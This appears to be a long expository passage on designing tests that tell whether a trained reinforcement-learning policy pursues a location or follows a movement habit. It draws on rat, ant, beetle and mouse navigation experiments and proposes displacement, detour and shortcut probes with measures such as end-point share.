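The same frozen policy can be used for every probe. Two probes, sliding the maze and starting on the opposite side, are enough to distinguish the three explanations. A policy that goes to the place would choose the place arm in both probes, and one that repeats a turn would choose the turn arm in both. A policy that follows a direction would choose the turn arm on the slid maze and the place arm when started on the opposite side.

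### Shifting the pool

In the Morris water task, a rat swims in a round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. The platform stays in one spot, but the rat starts from several points around the edge, so a fixed turn or sequence of movements won't always lead to it. Rats learned to swim straight to the platform from every start, and researchers generally took this as evidence that the rats knew its place in the room.

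In 2007 Derek Hamilton and colleagues checked this by training rats, removing the platform and sliding the pool sideways by 75 centimetres, half its width. The spot in the room where the platform had been was still under water, but now on the opposite side of the pool. The rats ignored it and swam to the spot that was in the same position relative to the pool as the platform had been. They kept searching there, although there had never been a platform in that part of the room.

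The effect is strong and has held up in several variations:

- Akers, Candelaria and Hamilton, in *Preweanling Rats Solve the Morris Water Task via Directional Navigation*, tested 24-day-old rats. With the pool shifted, seven of eight first entered the area around the pool-relative spot. With the pool left in place, six of eight first entered the area around the trained spot.
- More training did not change the result. Hamilton and colleagues gave rats 240 trials, about six times the usual number, with probes after 60, 120, 180 and 240. All eight rats in the shifted group went to the pool-relative spot first on every probe, and all eight in the unshifted group went to the trained spot.
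- People do much the same on a computer. Hamilton, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Control of rodent and human spatial navigation by room and apparatus cues*, trained students in a virtual pool and analysed the 18 who had learned direct routes. Seven of the nine with a shifted pool went to the pool-relative spot, and one went to the original place in the room.

Rats preferred the place in the room only when the pool's wall was barely visible. In *Evidence for a shift from place navigation to directional responding*, Hamilton, Akers and colleagues filled the pool almost to the brim and trained three groups of eight rats for 12, 24 or 36 trials before testing them with the pool shifted. Seven rats preferred the original place after 12 trials, though only weakly, compared with four after 24 and none after 36. This resembles Packard and McGaugh's finding, but here the early preference was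 for a place in the room. Packard and McGaugh's cross-maze results do not establish that, and Skinner and colleagues thought that the rats in that experiment had probably been following a direction early on.

### What "direction" means in the pool

Hamilton's group calls this behaviour "directional responding". The rats' behaviour was more sophisticated than the rule "go east" that the name suggests.

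Suppose the platform is on the east side of the pool, halfway between the centre and the wall. A rat starting at the north-west edge must swim mostly east to reach it, but one starting at the north-east edge must swim almost due south and slightly west, so no single compass heading works from both. On the probes, the rats also started from the north or south edge, where no training trial had started, and most still chose the correct heading for the shifted pool. They then searched at the right distance from the wall, whereas a rat that only swam east would have run into the wall.

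Akers and colleagues describe this as combining direction from objects in the room with distance from the pool wall. *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* offers another reading, in which the rats learned a position within the pool and used the room only to tell which side of the pool was which, since a plain circle looks the same from every side. Hamilton and colleagues accept that this is possible and think it may be hard to separate from their own explanation.

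In an earlier experiment, Hamilton and colleagues taught rats the task in a different room, then placed them on the platform in the test room for two minutes at a time without letting them swim there. When the experimenters shifted the pool, 12 of 16 rats went first to where the platform had been relative to the pool. These rats had never practised a heading in that room, so they may have learned where in the pool the platform was. But the preference for that spot was weak, and five of the 16 showed none.

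On either reading, the rats were pursuing a location relative to the pool, because their heading changed with their starting point. When testing a policy, it is easy to mistake this kind of pursuit for a movement habit. Suppose an experimenter draws the same maze further to the left in the image, and the mouse goes to the maze's corner instead of the point in the image where the corner used to be. This result refutes the explanation that the mouse seeks fixed image coordinates, but it does not show that the mouse follows a movement rule.

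### Choosing new starts for a policy

The cheese-maze mouse chooses among screen directions rather than body turns. A habit of turning left would depend on its last move, which a memoryless policy could use only if the image happened to show it. A habit of moving in one screen direction is more plausible, as with "move right" in CoinRun, but the usual cross-maze probe does not distinguish that habit from pursuit of a place.

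The most useful starts are on the far side of the location, where reaching it requires the opposite moves from those in training. Suppose an agent trained on an open 7 by 7 grid, always starting at the bottom left, with the reward in the middle at (4,4). From a new start at (6,6), an agent that pursues (4,4) moves down and left, while one that follows the rule "right if free, otherwise up" goes to (7,7). From (2,1), both would begin by moving right or up, so their first moves might look the same.

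New starting points could not separate the two explanations in the earlier grid example because the reward was in the top right corner, so no start could be above it or to its right. In such cases, the experimenter must also change the layout.

Like a detour, a far-side start may require moves that the agent has rarely made, so a failure is hard to interpret. It helps to check whether the agent moves left competently on ordinary levels when the walls leave no other way. If it does, but still heads away from the old location when started beyond it, an inability to move left is unlikely to explain the failure.

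### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists also test for habits without using new starting points, by checking whether an animal still performs a learned action after the reward has lost its value. The experimenter trains the animal to act for a certain food, then makes that food unattractive away from the task, either by letting the animal eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. Finally, the experimenter lets the animal act again but provides no food.

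The test must leave out the food, because an animal that found the unwanted food at the end of each run could gradually learn to stop running. If the animal runs less without that experience, it must be because it expects the food and no longer wants it. Psychologists call such an action goal-directed, and an action that continues regardless a habit.

Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, combined this test with the cross-maze probe. They trained 24 rats to run to one arm for chocolate pellets. Each rat had two probes from the opposite arm on different days, one after an hour of free access to the pellets and the other after an hour with its ordinary food. After ordinary food, 14 rats went to the trained place and 10 made the trained turn. After the pellets, 6 went to the place and 18 made the turn.

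The same rats thus changed their behaviour according to what they had just eaten. Kosaki and colleagues conclude that going to the place depended on wanting the pellets, while turning did not. They consider whether the rats might simply have been avoiding the place where the unwanted pellets had been. They find this unlikely, because the same rats had shown no equally strong preference for that place when they did want the pellets. In a second experiment, rats with damage to the hippocampus mostly made the turn whatever they had eaten. (The probe started from the opposite arm, so the "place" choices could again have been choices of direction.)

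This test doesn't carry over to the trained policies discussed here. A rat that has eaten too much chocolate arrives at the maze in a different state, which can affect its choice. A frozen, memoryless policy has no comparable state, because it receives only the image of the level, not the reward. If the experimenter sets the corner's reward to zero, neither the image nor the weights change, so the policy's action probabilities stay the same.

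The test would therefore label every such policy a habit, including both the chart of arrows to the corner and a policy that always presses "right". Kosaki and colleagues found that insensitivity to the reward's value tends to go with repeating a turn in rats. But every frozen policy is insensitive to the reward's value, so this insensitivity provides no evidence about whether the policy pursues a location.

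The experimenter could resume training with the corner's reward set to zero, but that changes the weights, and the result would depend on how the training algorithm responds to missing rewards. Lowering the critic's estimate for the corner would not change the actor's choices. The test would make sense for a policy whose observation included a signal of each outcome's current value, because the experimenter could change that signal without changing the weights. It might also work for a policy with a memory that receives its rewards as an input and has learned to respond to them. The CoinRun and maze agents have neither such a signal nor such a memory.

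## Displacing the agent: does it end at the same place?

A frozen policy can't respond to a change in the reward's value, but it can respond to being moved, because the image shows the agent's position. The displacement test therefore changes the agent's starting position, as the rat experiments did, but tries many more starts. The experimenter places the agent in squares all over the level and counts how many of them lead to the old location.

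The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed a similar test in *Environmental Determinants in Psychological Theories* (1939). In his example, a moving particle could be heading towards one object, away from another, or towards a line. To find out which, he proposed moving the particle to a different point and watching where it goes from there.

### The procedure

In a small level, the experimenter can start the agent from every free square. In a large one, the experimenter should sample squares on every side of the candidate location, near and far, including some well off the usual route. Only the agent's starting position should change. If the policy's choices are partly random, the experimenter should run it several times from each square.

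The reward object complicates the test because touching it ends the episode. If it stays in the level, it may also attract the agent, as the cheese sometimes did with the network that Mini and colleagues studied. Removing it gives the policy an image unlike any in its training. The test is therefore worth running both with and without the object.

Each run should continue to a fixed time limit, even if the agent reaches the location early. Without a limit, reaching the location is weak evidence that the agent is pursuing it, because even something that moves at random in one or two dimensions will eventually reach its goal unless boundaries or forces keep it away (Lee and McShea, 2020, *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*).

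The experimenter records the agent's path, its final position, when it first reaches the location and how many steps it spends nearby. The main measure is the end-point share, the fraction of starting squares for which the agent is at the location when time runs out.

Suppose an agent trained in an open 7 by 7 grid, starting at (1,4), halfway up the left side, with the reward directly opposite at (7,4). It might pursue (7,4), always press "right", or follow the rule "right if free, otherwise up". All three would have earned the reward every time. The experimenter now starts the agent from each of the other 48 squares:

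- An agent that pursues (7,4) ends there from all 48.
- One that always presses "right" ends there from only 6, the squares in the same row.
- One that follows the rule "right if free, otherwise up" always ends at (7,7), so its end-point share is zero. However, it passes through (7,4) on 27 of the 48 runs, so an experimenter who stopped each run at first contact would give it a success rate of 56%.

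### Equifinality, persistence and plasticity

Equifinality means reaching the same end from different starts or after different disturbances. Heider used it to explain how people recognize intentional action. Malle and Ickes (2000) write in *Fritz Heider* that he contrasted purposeful action with impersonal causes, where varied conditions produce varied effects. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* illustrates an impersonal cause with a leaf that goes wherever the wind blows it.

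An observer's impression that an agent "wants" to be somewhere is a poor substitute for counting how often it ends up there. In *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026) showed 80 participants short videos of two small wheeled robots among white boxes. One robot always stopped in the gap between two boxes that stood close together, and the other stopped beside various other boxes. Participants rated the first robot higher on agency, learning and efficiency, although a person was steering both by remote control.

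The philosopher Ernest Nagel held that goal-directed systems show persistence, the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to find a course to the goal from different starting points. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, applies both properties to food-seeking organisms, thermostats and torpedoes. Neither property requires a mind, and *Agency as Internal Control (2024)* states that goal-directedness in this sense needs no intentionality.

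Lee and McShea turned the two properties into measurements. Persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R),

where *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that bring the agent closer to the goal, and *R* is the fraction that would do so by chance. Random movement scores 0 on average and perfect pursuit scores 1. The correction matters because walls can make an agent look purposeful. In a maze without loops, exactly one of the moves open to the agent shortens its route to any given square, so *R* is 1/2 in a corridor and 1/3 at a three-way junction. In a dead end *R* is 1 and persistence is undefined, because there is only one way out.

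To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance, fit a straight line and take 1 divided by its slope. If each extra square of distance adds two steps to the path, plasticity is 0.5.

These measures can be very sensitive. In bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient, Lee and McShea found a persistence of only about 0.04 over most of the channel, so about 52% of moves went up the gradient. But they can't identify a goal. In the 7 by 7 example, the agent that always presses "right" gets closer to (7,4) with every move it completes, from anywhere in the grid, so its persistence is 1 wherever the formula applies. All six runs that arrive are perfectly direct, so its plasticity is also 1. Yet it misses the location from 42 of the 48 starting squares. Lee and McShea designed the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed,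 and they warn that no score can settle whether a system is goal-directed.

### Flint's version for physical systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines a similar idea without separating the agent from its surroundings. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. In one of Flint's examples, a sleeping dog that someone moves a few inches still finds its water bowl when it wakes. By contrast, moving one billiard ball while the others are in motion will probably leave the balls in a quite different arrangement when they come to rest.

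A displacement test maps the old location's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting positions from which the agent ends up there. The end-point share estimates how much of the level the basin covers, but the map is more informative because it also shows where the basin ends.

One of Flint's examples shows how easy it is to miss an edge. A short program finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess to reduce an error. Flint overwrites the guess while the program is running, and the program still arrives at 1.414. He writes that the first guess can be any number, but the error he uses, (*x*² − 2)², is equally small at −1.414, and the program goes there instead if it starts from a negative guess. Trying only modest positive numbers would not reveal this.

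Flint measures robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. A ball in a valley still reaches the bottom after someone moves it, but not if a barrier blocks its way. A robot charged with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. Flint counts the ball alone as a weak optimizing system. Nagel denied that a ball rolling in a bowl is goal-directed, because it has no internal parts that respond to one another to correct its course. The ball passes a displacement test, so the test can't settle this disagreement.

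### Moving the agent in the middle of a run

A memoryless policy acts the same whether the agent is moved to a new place halfway through a run or started there, as long as the level looks the same and is in the same state. The interruption therefore doesn't make the test more demanding, and persistence adds nothing to plasticity here. The same is true of Flint's program, where overwriting the guess with 5 has the same effect on later guesses as starting from 5.

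But the two situations must match in everything that affects the game. A CoinRun character lifted in mid-jump may still be moving when the experimenter puts it down, while one at the start of a level is standing still. The enemies will also have moved.

In a maze where nothing else moves, the experimenter can exploit this property and skip the runs altogether. Showing the network one image for each square gives the probability *T*(*s*, *s′*) that an agent in square *s* will be in square *s′* one step later. Multiplying this table by itself gives the probabilities after two steps, and its *H*th power, *T*^*H*, gives them after *H* steps. The end-point share for a location *g*, averaged over *n* starting squares, is then

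(1/*n*) Σ *T*^*H*(*s*, *g*),

where the sum runs over those squares. Even a 25 by 25 maze needs at most 625 images, and the result includes every wrong turn the policy might take.

A recurrent policy, however, carries information from step to step. After the move, it might still have its earlier destination in memory, or it might carry on with the rest of a plan that no longer fits its position. The experimenter can separate the effect of memory from that of position by moving the agent to the same square twice, once with its memory intact and once with it reset. If the two runs differ consistently, the memory must be causing the difference.

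### Displaced ants and a displaced beetle

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* wanders far from its nest to find food, then returns fairly directly. *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants* explains that the ant gets its direction from the sky and its distance from its steps, and combines them into a continuously updated estimate of the way home, a process biologists call path integration. If an experimenter carries the ant sideways, the ant takes no steps, so its estimate doesn't change and becomes outdated.

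*The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing* reports a related test in which experimenters caught ants at a feeder 125 cm from their nest and moved them 50 cm to one side. The ants first ran in the direction that would have led them from the feeder to the nest. On average, the 10 ants moved left ran 48 cm in that direction and the 14 moved right ran 65 cm. They then curved towards the nest.

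Dung beetles that navigate without landmarks made no such correction. In *A dung beetle that path integrates without the use of landmarks*, experimenters moved 27 beetles, along with their feeder, 50 cm left, right, towards the burrow or away from it. The beetles ran parallel to their old route and then searched in the wrong place. The centre of the search shifted by 0.94 cm for each centimetre of sideways displacement and by 0.87 cm for each centimetre along the route.

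On a map, the start of such a run looks just like a habit of moving in a fixed direction. The search is evidence against a purely directional habit, which wouldn't specify when to stop. But the beetles had already made several trips from the same feeder, so a memorized run of fixed length would produce much the same result.

The experimenter can apply the beetle measurement to policies by plotting end position against starting position, separately for each axis. An agent that pursues a location should give a slope of zero on both axes. In the 7 by 7 example, the agent that always presses "right" gives a slope of zero horizontally, because the wall stops it, but a slope of one vertically, because it ends in the row it started in.

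An animal that misses its nest by the distance somebody carried it may be wrong about where it is. This explanation doesn't apply to a memoryless policy, which keeps no running estimate of its position that could go out of date.

### What the agent does on arrival

An agent that reaches the location may stop there, hover around it or continue past it. Its behavior after arrival needs a separate measurement, because two policies can reach a location equally often but behave quite differently once there.

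If a returning ant doesn't find its nest where it expects to, it starts to search. *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* describes loops of increasing size that repeatedly bring *Cataglyphis fortis* back to the spot its path integration indicated, with wider searches after longer trips. According to *Varieties of visual navigation in insects*, other desert ants search in much the same way. Repeated returns to a spot are better evidence that an agent is pursuing it than a long stay there, since the agent may just be stuck.

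For a trained policy, the experimenter can count how often the agent leaves the location and comes back, and measure what share of the remaining steps it spends within, say, two squares of it. These numbers need a baseline, because even a random walker lingers in dead ends. The baseline could be the time the same policy spends in similar dead ends elsewhere.

This measurement is of little use in the corner of a maze. A mouse that keeps trying to move up or right stays in the top-right corner, just as a mouse that was seeking that corner would. The test needs a location the agent can overshoot, such as (7,4) in the 7 by 7 example, where an agent can continue up or down the right-hand column.

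Moving past the location is weaker evidence of a fixed habit than it seems. Training episodes in CoinRun and the cheese maze ended at the reward, so a policy could navigate to the location from everywhere else and still do something arbitrary once there. It therefore helps to place the agent slightly beyond the location as well. If it comes back from (7,6) to (7,4), wanders off and comes back again, the returns are good evidence that it pursues (7,4), and the wandering is little evidence against that. An experimenter who trains the agent can also avoid the problem by letting episodes continue after the agent reaches the location and rewarding it for each step it stays there.

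### Changing what the actions do

One could also leave the agent where it is and change the effect of its actions, for instance by making the "right" button move it left. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse slipped three times out of four, the two probabilities would swap, and a mouse that knew this would start going left.

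Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A frozen policy wouldn't adapt, so they conclude that a trained policy is generally not an agent by this definition, although the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in the changed world. They draw a similar distinction between a thermostat and its designers.

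This is a reasonable way to identify what is doing the optimizing, but it can't help to distinguish a pursued location from a movement rule. Suppose the experimenter swaps "left" and "right" in the 7 by 7 grid and starts the agent at (4,4). A policy that pursues (7,4) presses "right", moves left, sees that the target is still to its right and presses "right" again, until it is stuck against the left wall. A policy that always presses "right" does exactly the same. Without a memory, neither can notice that its actions are having the wrong effect. (A recurrent policy might, if training had included such changes.)

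Replacing one action in ten with a random one is a milder disturbance that can separate them. The buttons keep their trained meanings, but the agent sometimes slips into another row. An agent that pursues (7,4) returns to the fourth row, whereas one that always presses "right" never corrects the error. For a memoryless policy, each slip is a small displacement, so this test adds nothing if the experimenter has already tested every square, but it is useful in games too large for that.

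### Telling inability from the absence of a goal

A low end-point share might mean that the policy doesn't pursue the location, or that it can't find its way there from unfamiliar squares. The desert ant *Melophorus bagoti* seems to be an example of the second. Before they start foraging, these ants make short learning walks around the nest. In *Learning walks in an Australian desert ant, Melophorus bagoti*, experimenters caught ants returning from their first such walk and released them to the north or south of the nest. From 2 m away, most set off towards it, but from 4 m their headings were scattered. The ants were trying to get into the nest when the experimenters caught them, so those released at 4 m probably didn't know the way.

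A single average over both distances would have hidden this. Lee and McShea recommend scoring regions separately for the same reason. They imagine a blindfolded person searching a field for a pizza that can be smelled only from within 10 metres. Beyond that distance the person's persistence is zero, however hungry they are. For a policy, the relevant distance may be how far a square lies from the policy's usual routes. If the end-point share is high along those routes and falls off gradually on all sides, inability is a plausible explanation for the drop.

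How the agent fails also matters. If it ends up in scattered places, or its action probabilities are nearly equal, it probably has no useful response to those squares. If it goes to the same other place every time, choosing its actions with high probability, a different hypothesis probably describes it better. For example, the policy "right if free, otherwise up" always goes to (7,7).

The most direct check is to put the reward back where it was in training and repeat the failed runs from the same squares. If the agent still doesn't get there, it probably can't navigate from those squares, and its earlier failures are weak evidence of what it pursues. If it does get there, it can make the journey, but only when the reward object is visible there, which would count against the hypothesis that it pursues the location alone.

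## New obstacles and new shortcuts

A policy that reaches the old location from every square of a familiar level may still depend on a clear path to it. In a detour test, the experimenter blocks the usual route so that the agent can reach the location only by first moving away from it. In a shortcut test, the experimenter instead opens a shorter route that the agent has never used. Both tests change the best route to the location without moving the location itself.

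### Grading obstacles

How much a detour shows depends on the shape of the obstacle. Take the 7 by 7 grid again, with training runs from (1,4) to a reward at (7,4). Three policies would have earned the reward every time:

- A movement rule, "right if free, otherwise up".
- A sliding rule, which moves right if it can, otherwise back towards row 4, otherwise up, and which stops at (7,4).
- A planner, which takes the shortest open route to (7,4).

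The pocket in the last row of the table is a dead end open only to the left. It has walls on (5,4) and on columns 3 to 5 of rows 3 and 5.

| Obstacle | Start | Movement rule | Sliding rule | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single block on (4,4) | (1,4) | gets past, ends at (7,7) | (7,4) in 8 moves | (7,4) in 8 moves |
| Wall along column 4, open only at the top | (1,4) | gets past, ends at (7,7) | stuck | (7,4) in 12 moves |
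| Wall along column 4, open only at the bottom | (1,4) | stuck at (3,7) | stuck | (7,4) in 12 moves |
| Pocket | (4,4) | stuck | stuck | (7,4) in 11 moves |

All three policies get past the single block, so it does little to distinguish them. The long wall requires sideways travel and stops the sliding rule, which keeps stepping up one square and back down. The movement rule gets around the wall when the opening is at the top, but only because it happens to try "up" next. An experimenter who never moved the opening to the bottom would mistake this for a detour toward a pursued location.

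The pocket is the hardest because the shortest way out begins with four moves away from the target. These moves raise the distance to (7,4), measured as if there were no walls, from 3 to 7. The pocket is a deeper version of the dead end at (4,4) described earlier. However, some simple wall-following rules get out of pockets without planning.

Pockets have an odd effect on memoryless policies. Suppose the policy always chooses the same action in the same square. If it walks into the pocket and then steps back to a square it has already visited, it makes the same move as before and walks in again. Such a policy can't try the blocked way, discover the problem and turn back, as a rat would. If it starts outside the pocket, it either avoids it or stays in it for good. (A policy with some randomness can get out by luck, so the experimenter should record how long it takes.)

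The first few moves are therefore the most useful to watch. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* describes how these moves changed in mice swimming to a platform behind a barrier. In early trials, the mice set off towards the visible platform. With practice, they set off at a wider angle to it, which shortened the trip round the barrier's end. A memoryless policy that sees the whole level could choose this wider angle on its first run.

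### Blocking a route in the cheese maze

The cheese maze needs a different procedure because its mazes have no loops. Blocking any point on the mouse's route to the corner makes the corner unreachable, so the experimenter must also open a wall elsewhere to reconnect the two parts of the maze.

Closing one passage splits the maze in two, and opening another between the halves reconnects it without creating a loop. The new maze looks like any other training level, so unfamiliarity can't easily explain a failure. A shortcut test opens a wall without closing anything, which creates a loop. The mouse never met loops in training, so unfamiliarity could explain a failure on that test.

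### Controls

The first control is to place the same obstacle where it doesn't block a useful route. If the agent then wanders or freezes, the unfamiliar image is disrupting its behavior, and its failure on the real detour is weak evidence about what it pursues. For a shortcut, the matching control is an opening that creates a loop without shortening the route.

Detours are also longer than ordinary routes, so a policy that occasionally errs is more likely to do so along the way. A policy that picks the right move 95% of the time completes 3 moves without an error in 86% of runs, but 11 moves in only 57%. The experimenter should therefore compare the detour with an unobstructed run of the same length. For the pocket, this requires a larger grid, because no square of the open 7 by 7 grid is more than 9 moves from (7,4).

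Finally, the policy must be able to make the moves needed to get around the wall. As with failed displacement runs, the experimenter can check this by putting the reward object back at the old location, now behind the wall.

A shortcut should also start with a move that the rival rule would not make. If the experimenter opens the pocket by removing the wall on (5,4), the target is 3 moves to the right, and all three policies leave immediately. Removing the wall on (4,3) is a better test because it opens a 7-move route that begins with a step down, and only the planner takes it.

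### The blocked-path maze

Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik built the best-known animal detour test in 1930. Three paths of different lengths led from the start to the food. The shortest, path 1, shared its last stretch with path 2, and path 3 joined them closer to the food. A block at point A closed path 1 before path 2 joined it, so path 2 became the best choice. A block at point B, on the shared stretch, closed both path 1 and path 2, so only path 3 still led to the food.

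*Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) reproduced the procedure with simulated rats. Training lasted 14 days, with 12 trials a day. The first day had no blocks. On each later day, 10 of the 12 trials had the block at A, so an animal had 130 opportunities to learn "if path 1 is blocked, take path 2". Seven trials with the block at B followed. An animal that had learned only that habit should have tried path 2 again, but Tolman and Honzik's rats tended to go to path 3.

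This design is clever because the trained response differs from the correct one, and the entrance to path 2 looks the same in both conditions. However, the rats had already run all three paths. Singer, Abroms and Zentall (2006) point out in *Formation of a Simple Cognitive Map by Rats* that the experiment therefore did not test whether a rat can choose a path it has never used.

### The sunburst maze

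In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) base their experiment on a definition of what it means for a rat to expect food at a certain location. They considered defining it as running down the trained path when hungry and put back on that path. They rejected this because it made their theory differ from the rival habit theory only in vocabulary. Under their new definition, the experimenter blocks the trained path and offers others, and the rat expects food at the location if it takes the path that points straight there.

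The experimenters trained 56 rats to cross a round table, enter an alley and follow a path with several right-angled turns to the food. After five complete runs, each rat had one test. They blocked the alley and added 18 new paths radiating from the table, 10 degrees apart. Three rats made no choice. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) chose path 6, which ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Only 9% chose either of the two paths nearest the trained one.

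The result became a classic, but it has replicated poorly. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected 13 published studies containing 47 experiments, including the original. The animals, or in some cases people, preferred the shortcut in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred a path next to the trained one, and in 26% they had no clear preference. In the rest, they preferred outermost paths, paths marked by a cue or paths with no special feature.

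No single flaw explains why the original came out so differently, but several details matter to anyone designing such a test:

- The only lamp in the room stood just behind the food. Tolman and colleagues replied that paths 5 and 7 offered a similar view of it, yet only five rats took them. Later experimenters moved the lamp, and rats almost never followed it. Some human participants did follow it in virtual versions of the maze.
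- The six paths on the far left were shorter, because the room was too small, and the experimenters left them out of the results. If a rat chose one of them, they counted its next choice instead.
- A choice counted only when the rat reached the end of a path. Every rat explored more than one path first, and the average decision took three and a half minutes.

Another critic, David Olton, argued that a rat whose route is blocked might sensibly try to rejoin it beyond the block, so even a rat that knows exactly where the food is could reasonably choose a neighbouring path. But Duvelle and Grieves found that rats did not prefer whichever neighbouring path was more likely to meet the old route. In one set of experiments, even untrained rats tended to choose neighbouring paths, so the apparatus itself must have encouraged the choice.

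An experimenter can check for the same bias by training a second policy with the reward somewhere else and running it on the same layouts. If it takes the new route as often as the first policy does, the layout probably explains the choice.

An individual may also fail to take a shortcut despite knowing where the goal is. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, tested people in a virtual version of the maze. Without a distinctive cue near the goal, participants did not choose the most direct corridor. But the group that most often took the shortcut was no better than the others at pointing to the goal.

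Simpler mazes provide better evidence for shortcuts. Singer and colleagues trained rats in a maze with three parallel arms, with food at the ends of the middle arm and one side arm. On test trials they closed the side arms and opened two new alleys from the end of the middle arm, one to each side. When all the arms looked alike, 10 rats chose the correct alley on 49% of trials, which is chance. When the side arms had different linings during training, 15 of 20 new rats chose correctly on the first test. The linings were not visible from the choice point, and both ends contained food during the tests, so neither the linings nor the food could have drawn the rats to the correct side.

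A more recent study, *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, reports that mice trained to find food at one site and then at another could travel directly between the two, even though that route had never earned them food.

### Removing an obstacle that mice had learned

Mice run for shelter when something frightens them, so experimenters can study their routes without weeks of training. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* used raised runways between a threatening area and a shelter. Mice explored for about ten minutes before the first threat. When the straight runway was a dead end, they took one of the two side routes in 82% of 61 escapes. When the straight runway was open, they took it in 60% of 47 escapes. The open runway is the control, showing that the mice did not simply prefer side routes.

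In 2021, Philip Shamash, Tiago Branco and colleagues let mice explore a platform with a wall between the threatening area and the shelter, then took the wall away. The mice often ran to where the end of the wall had been, although they could now have run straight to the shelter. Either they remembered the spot or they were repeating a movement that had worked before.

Follow-up experiments by Shamash, Lee and colleagues (2023) in *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* help to separate these explanations. After mice explored for 20 minutes with the wall in place, 42% of their escapes on the left side headed for the missing edge. In another group, whenever an exploring mouse ran from the threatening area towards the left edge, the experimenters used light from an attached fibre to activate part of its brain, making it stop and turn. Only 13% of this group's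 later escapes headed for the edge, so practising the run mattered.

But the mice were doing more than repeating the practised run. In another group, the experimenters blocked runs to the edge that started in the threat zone and allowed those that started beside it. When frightened in the threat zone, these mice still headed for the edge in 63% of 19 escapes. Across 207 escapes, a mouse's position relative to the missing wall significantly predicted whether it would head for the edge, while its distance from the start of an earlier practice run did not. Mice that started just in front of where the wall had stood, near the shelter, ran directly home.

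This is good evidence that the mice used a remembered place, but going there was inflexible because the detour was no longer needed. A policy could similarly pursue an intermediate location because a wall once made it useful, and an experimenter who looked only for the final destination would miss that location.

Shamash and colleagues also ran the test on simulated agents. An agent that had learned a value for each action in each square kept detouring around where the wall had been, and so did a planner that updated its map slowly. A planner that updated its map immediately went straight to the shelter 94% of the time. An agent that keeps taking an old detour may therefore be planning from an outdated map. A memoryless policy that sees the whole level has no outdated map to plan from. If it still takes the detour, training must have built that route into its weights, which could happen if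 the wall was always in the same place during training.

### Detours and shortcuts in artificial agents

The largest ready-made collection of such tasks for artificial agents is the Animal-AI Testbed, a set of 900 small three-dimensional arenas modelled on animal experiments. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) uses the testbed to study language models and lists getting around obstacles among the abilities the testbed covers. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) supplies agents that act at random and agents with hand-written rules, which can serve as baselines. These tasks reward the agent for reaching objects, so a good score mainly shows that it can make detours. An experimenter would still have to test whether it makes them to reach an old location.

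Banino and colleagues (2018) studied shortcuts through newly opened doors. They trained a network to track its position from its own movements. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the network developed units resembling grid cells, which are nerve cells that help animals measure distance and direction. These units helped an agent take shortcuts. Duvelle and Grieves group this work with models that add up past movements to find a straight line to the goal. Such an agent is pursuing a location, but that alone would not get it out of a dead end. Shortcuts and dead ends therefore test different abilities, and a policy can pass one test and fail the other.

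Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents that could not see and found walls only by bumping into them. At each step an agent received the coordinates of its goal, its own position and the direction it was facing. In houses it had never visited, it reached the goal in 95.1% of runs. A simple algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits succeeded in 100%, given a hint about which way to turn. Success rate alone would not have shown the trained agent's advantage, which was in efficiency. On a score that gives 100 for always taking the shortest route, the agent got 62.9 and the algorithm 46.

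Wijmans and colleagues then copied an agent's memory at the end of a run into a second agent and gave it the same journey. The second agent did much better with this memory than without it, and it typically skipped the excursions the first agent had made while feeling its way around obstacles. The memory also helped it make the journey in reverse. Replaying the first agent's moves would not explain either result.

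Agents without memory almost never reached the goal, which is unsurprising because they couldn't see the walls. An agent trained in a single house, with the same coordinates throughout, memorized the shortest paths. It succeeded in 100% of runs in that house and in none elsewhere. It always had the goal's coordinates, so an agent can have the information needed to pursue a location without learning to use it flexibly.

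Two papers from 2025 report shortcuts in other kinds of agents. *From Memories to Maps* trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to learn new mazes from recent experience without changing its weights. The transformer took shortcuts to the reward in over 60% of test simulations, compared with 2% for a policy acting by chance. A policy that simply headed toward the reward would have been a more informative comparison. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, agents with memory found shorter routes, including shortcuts around obstacles, as they repeated the same maze. The paper acknowledges that reaching the goal quickly after several trials does not show whether an agent has memorized patterns or learned how places are related.

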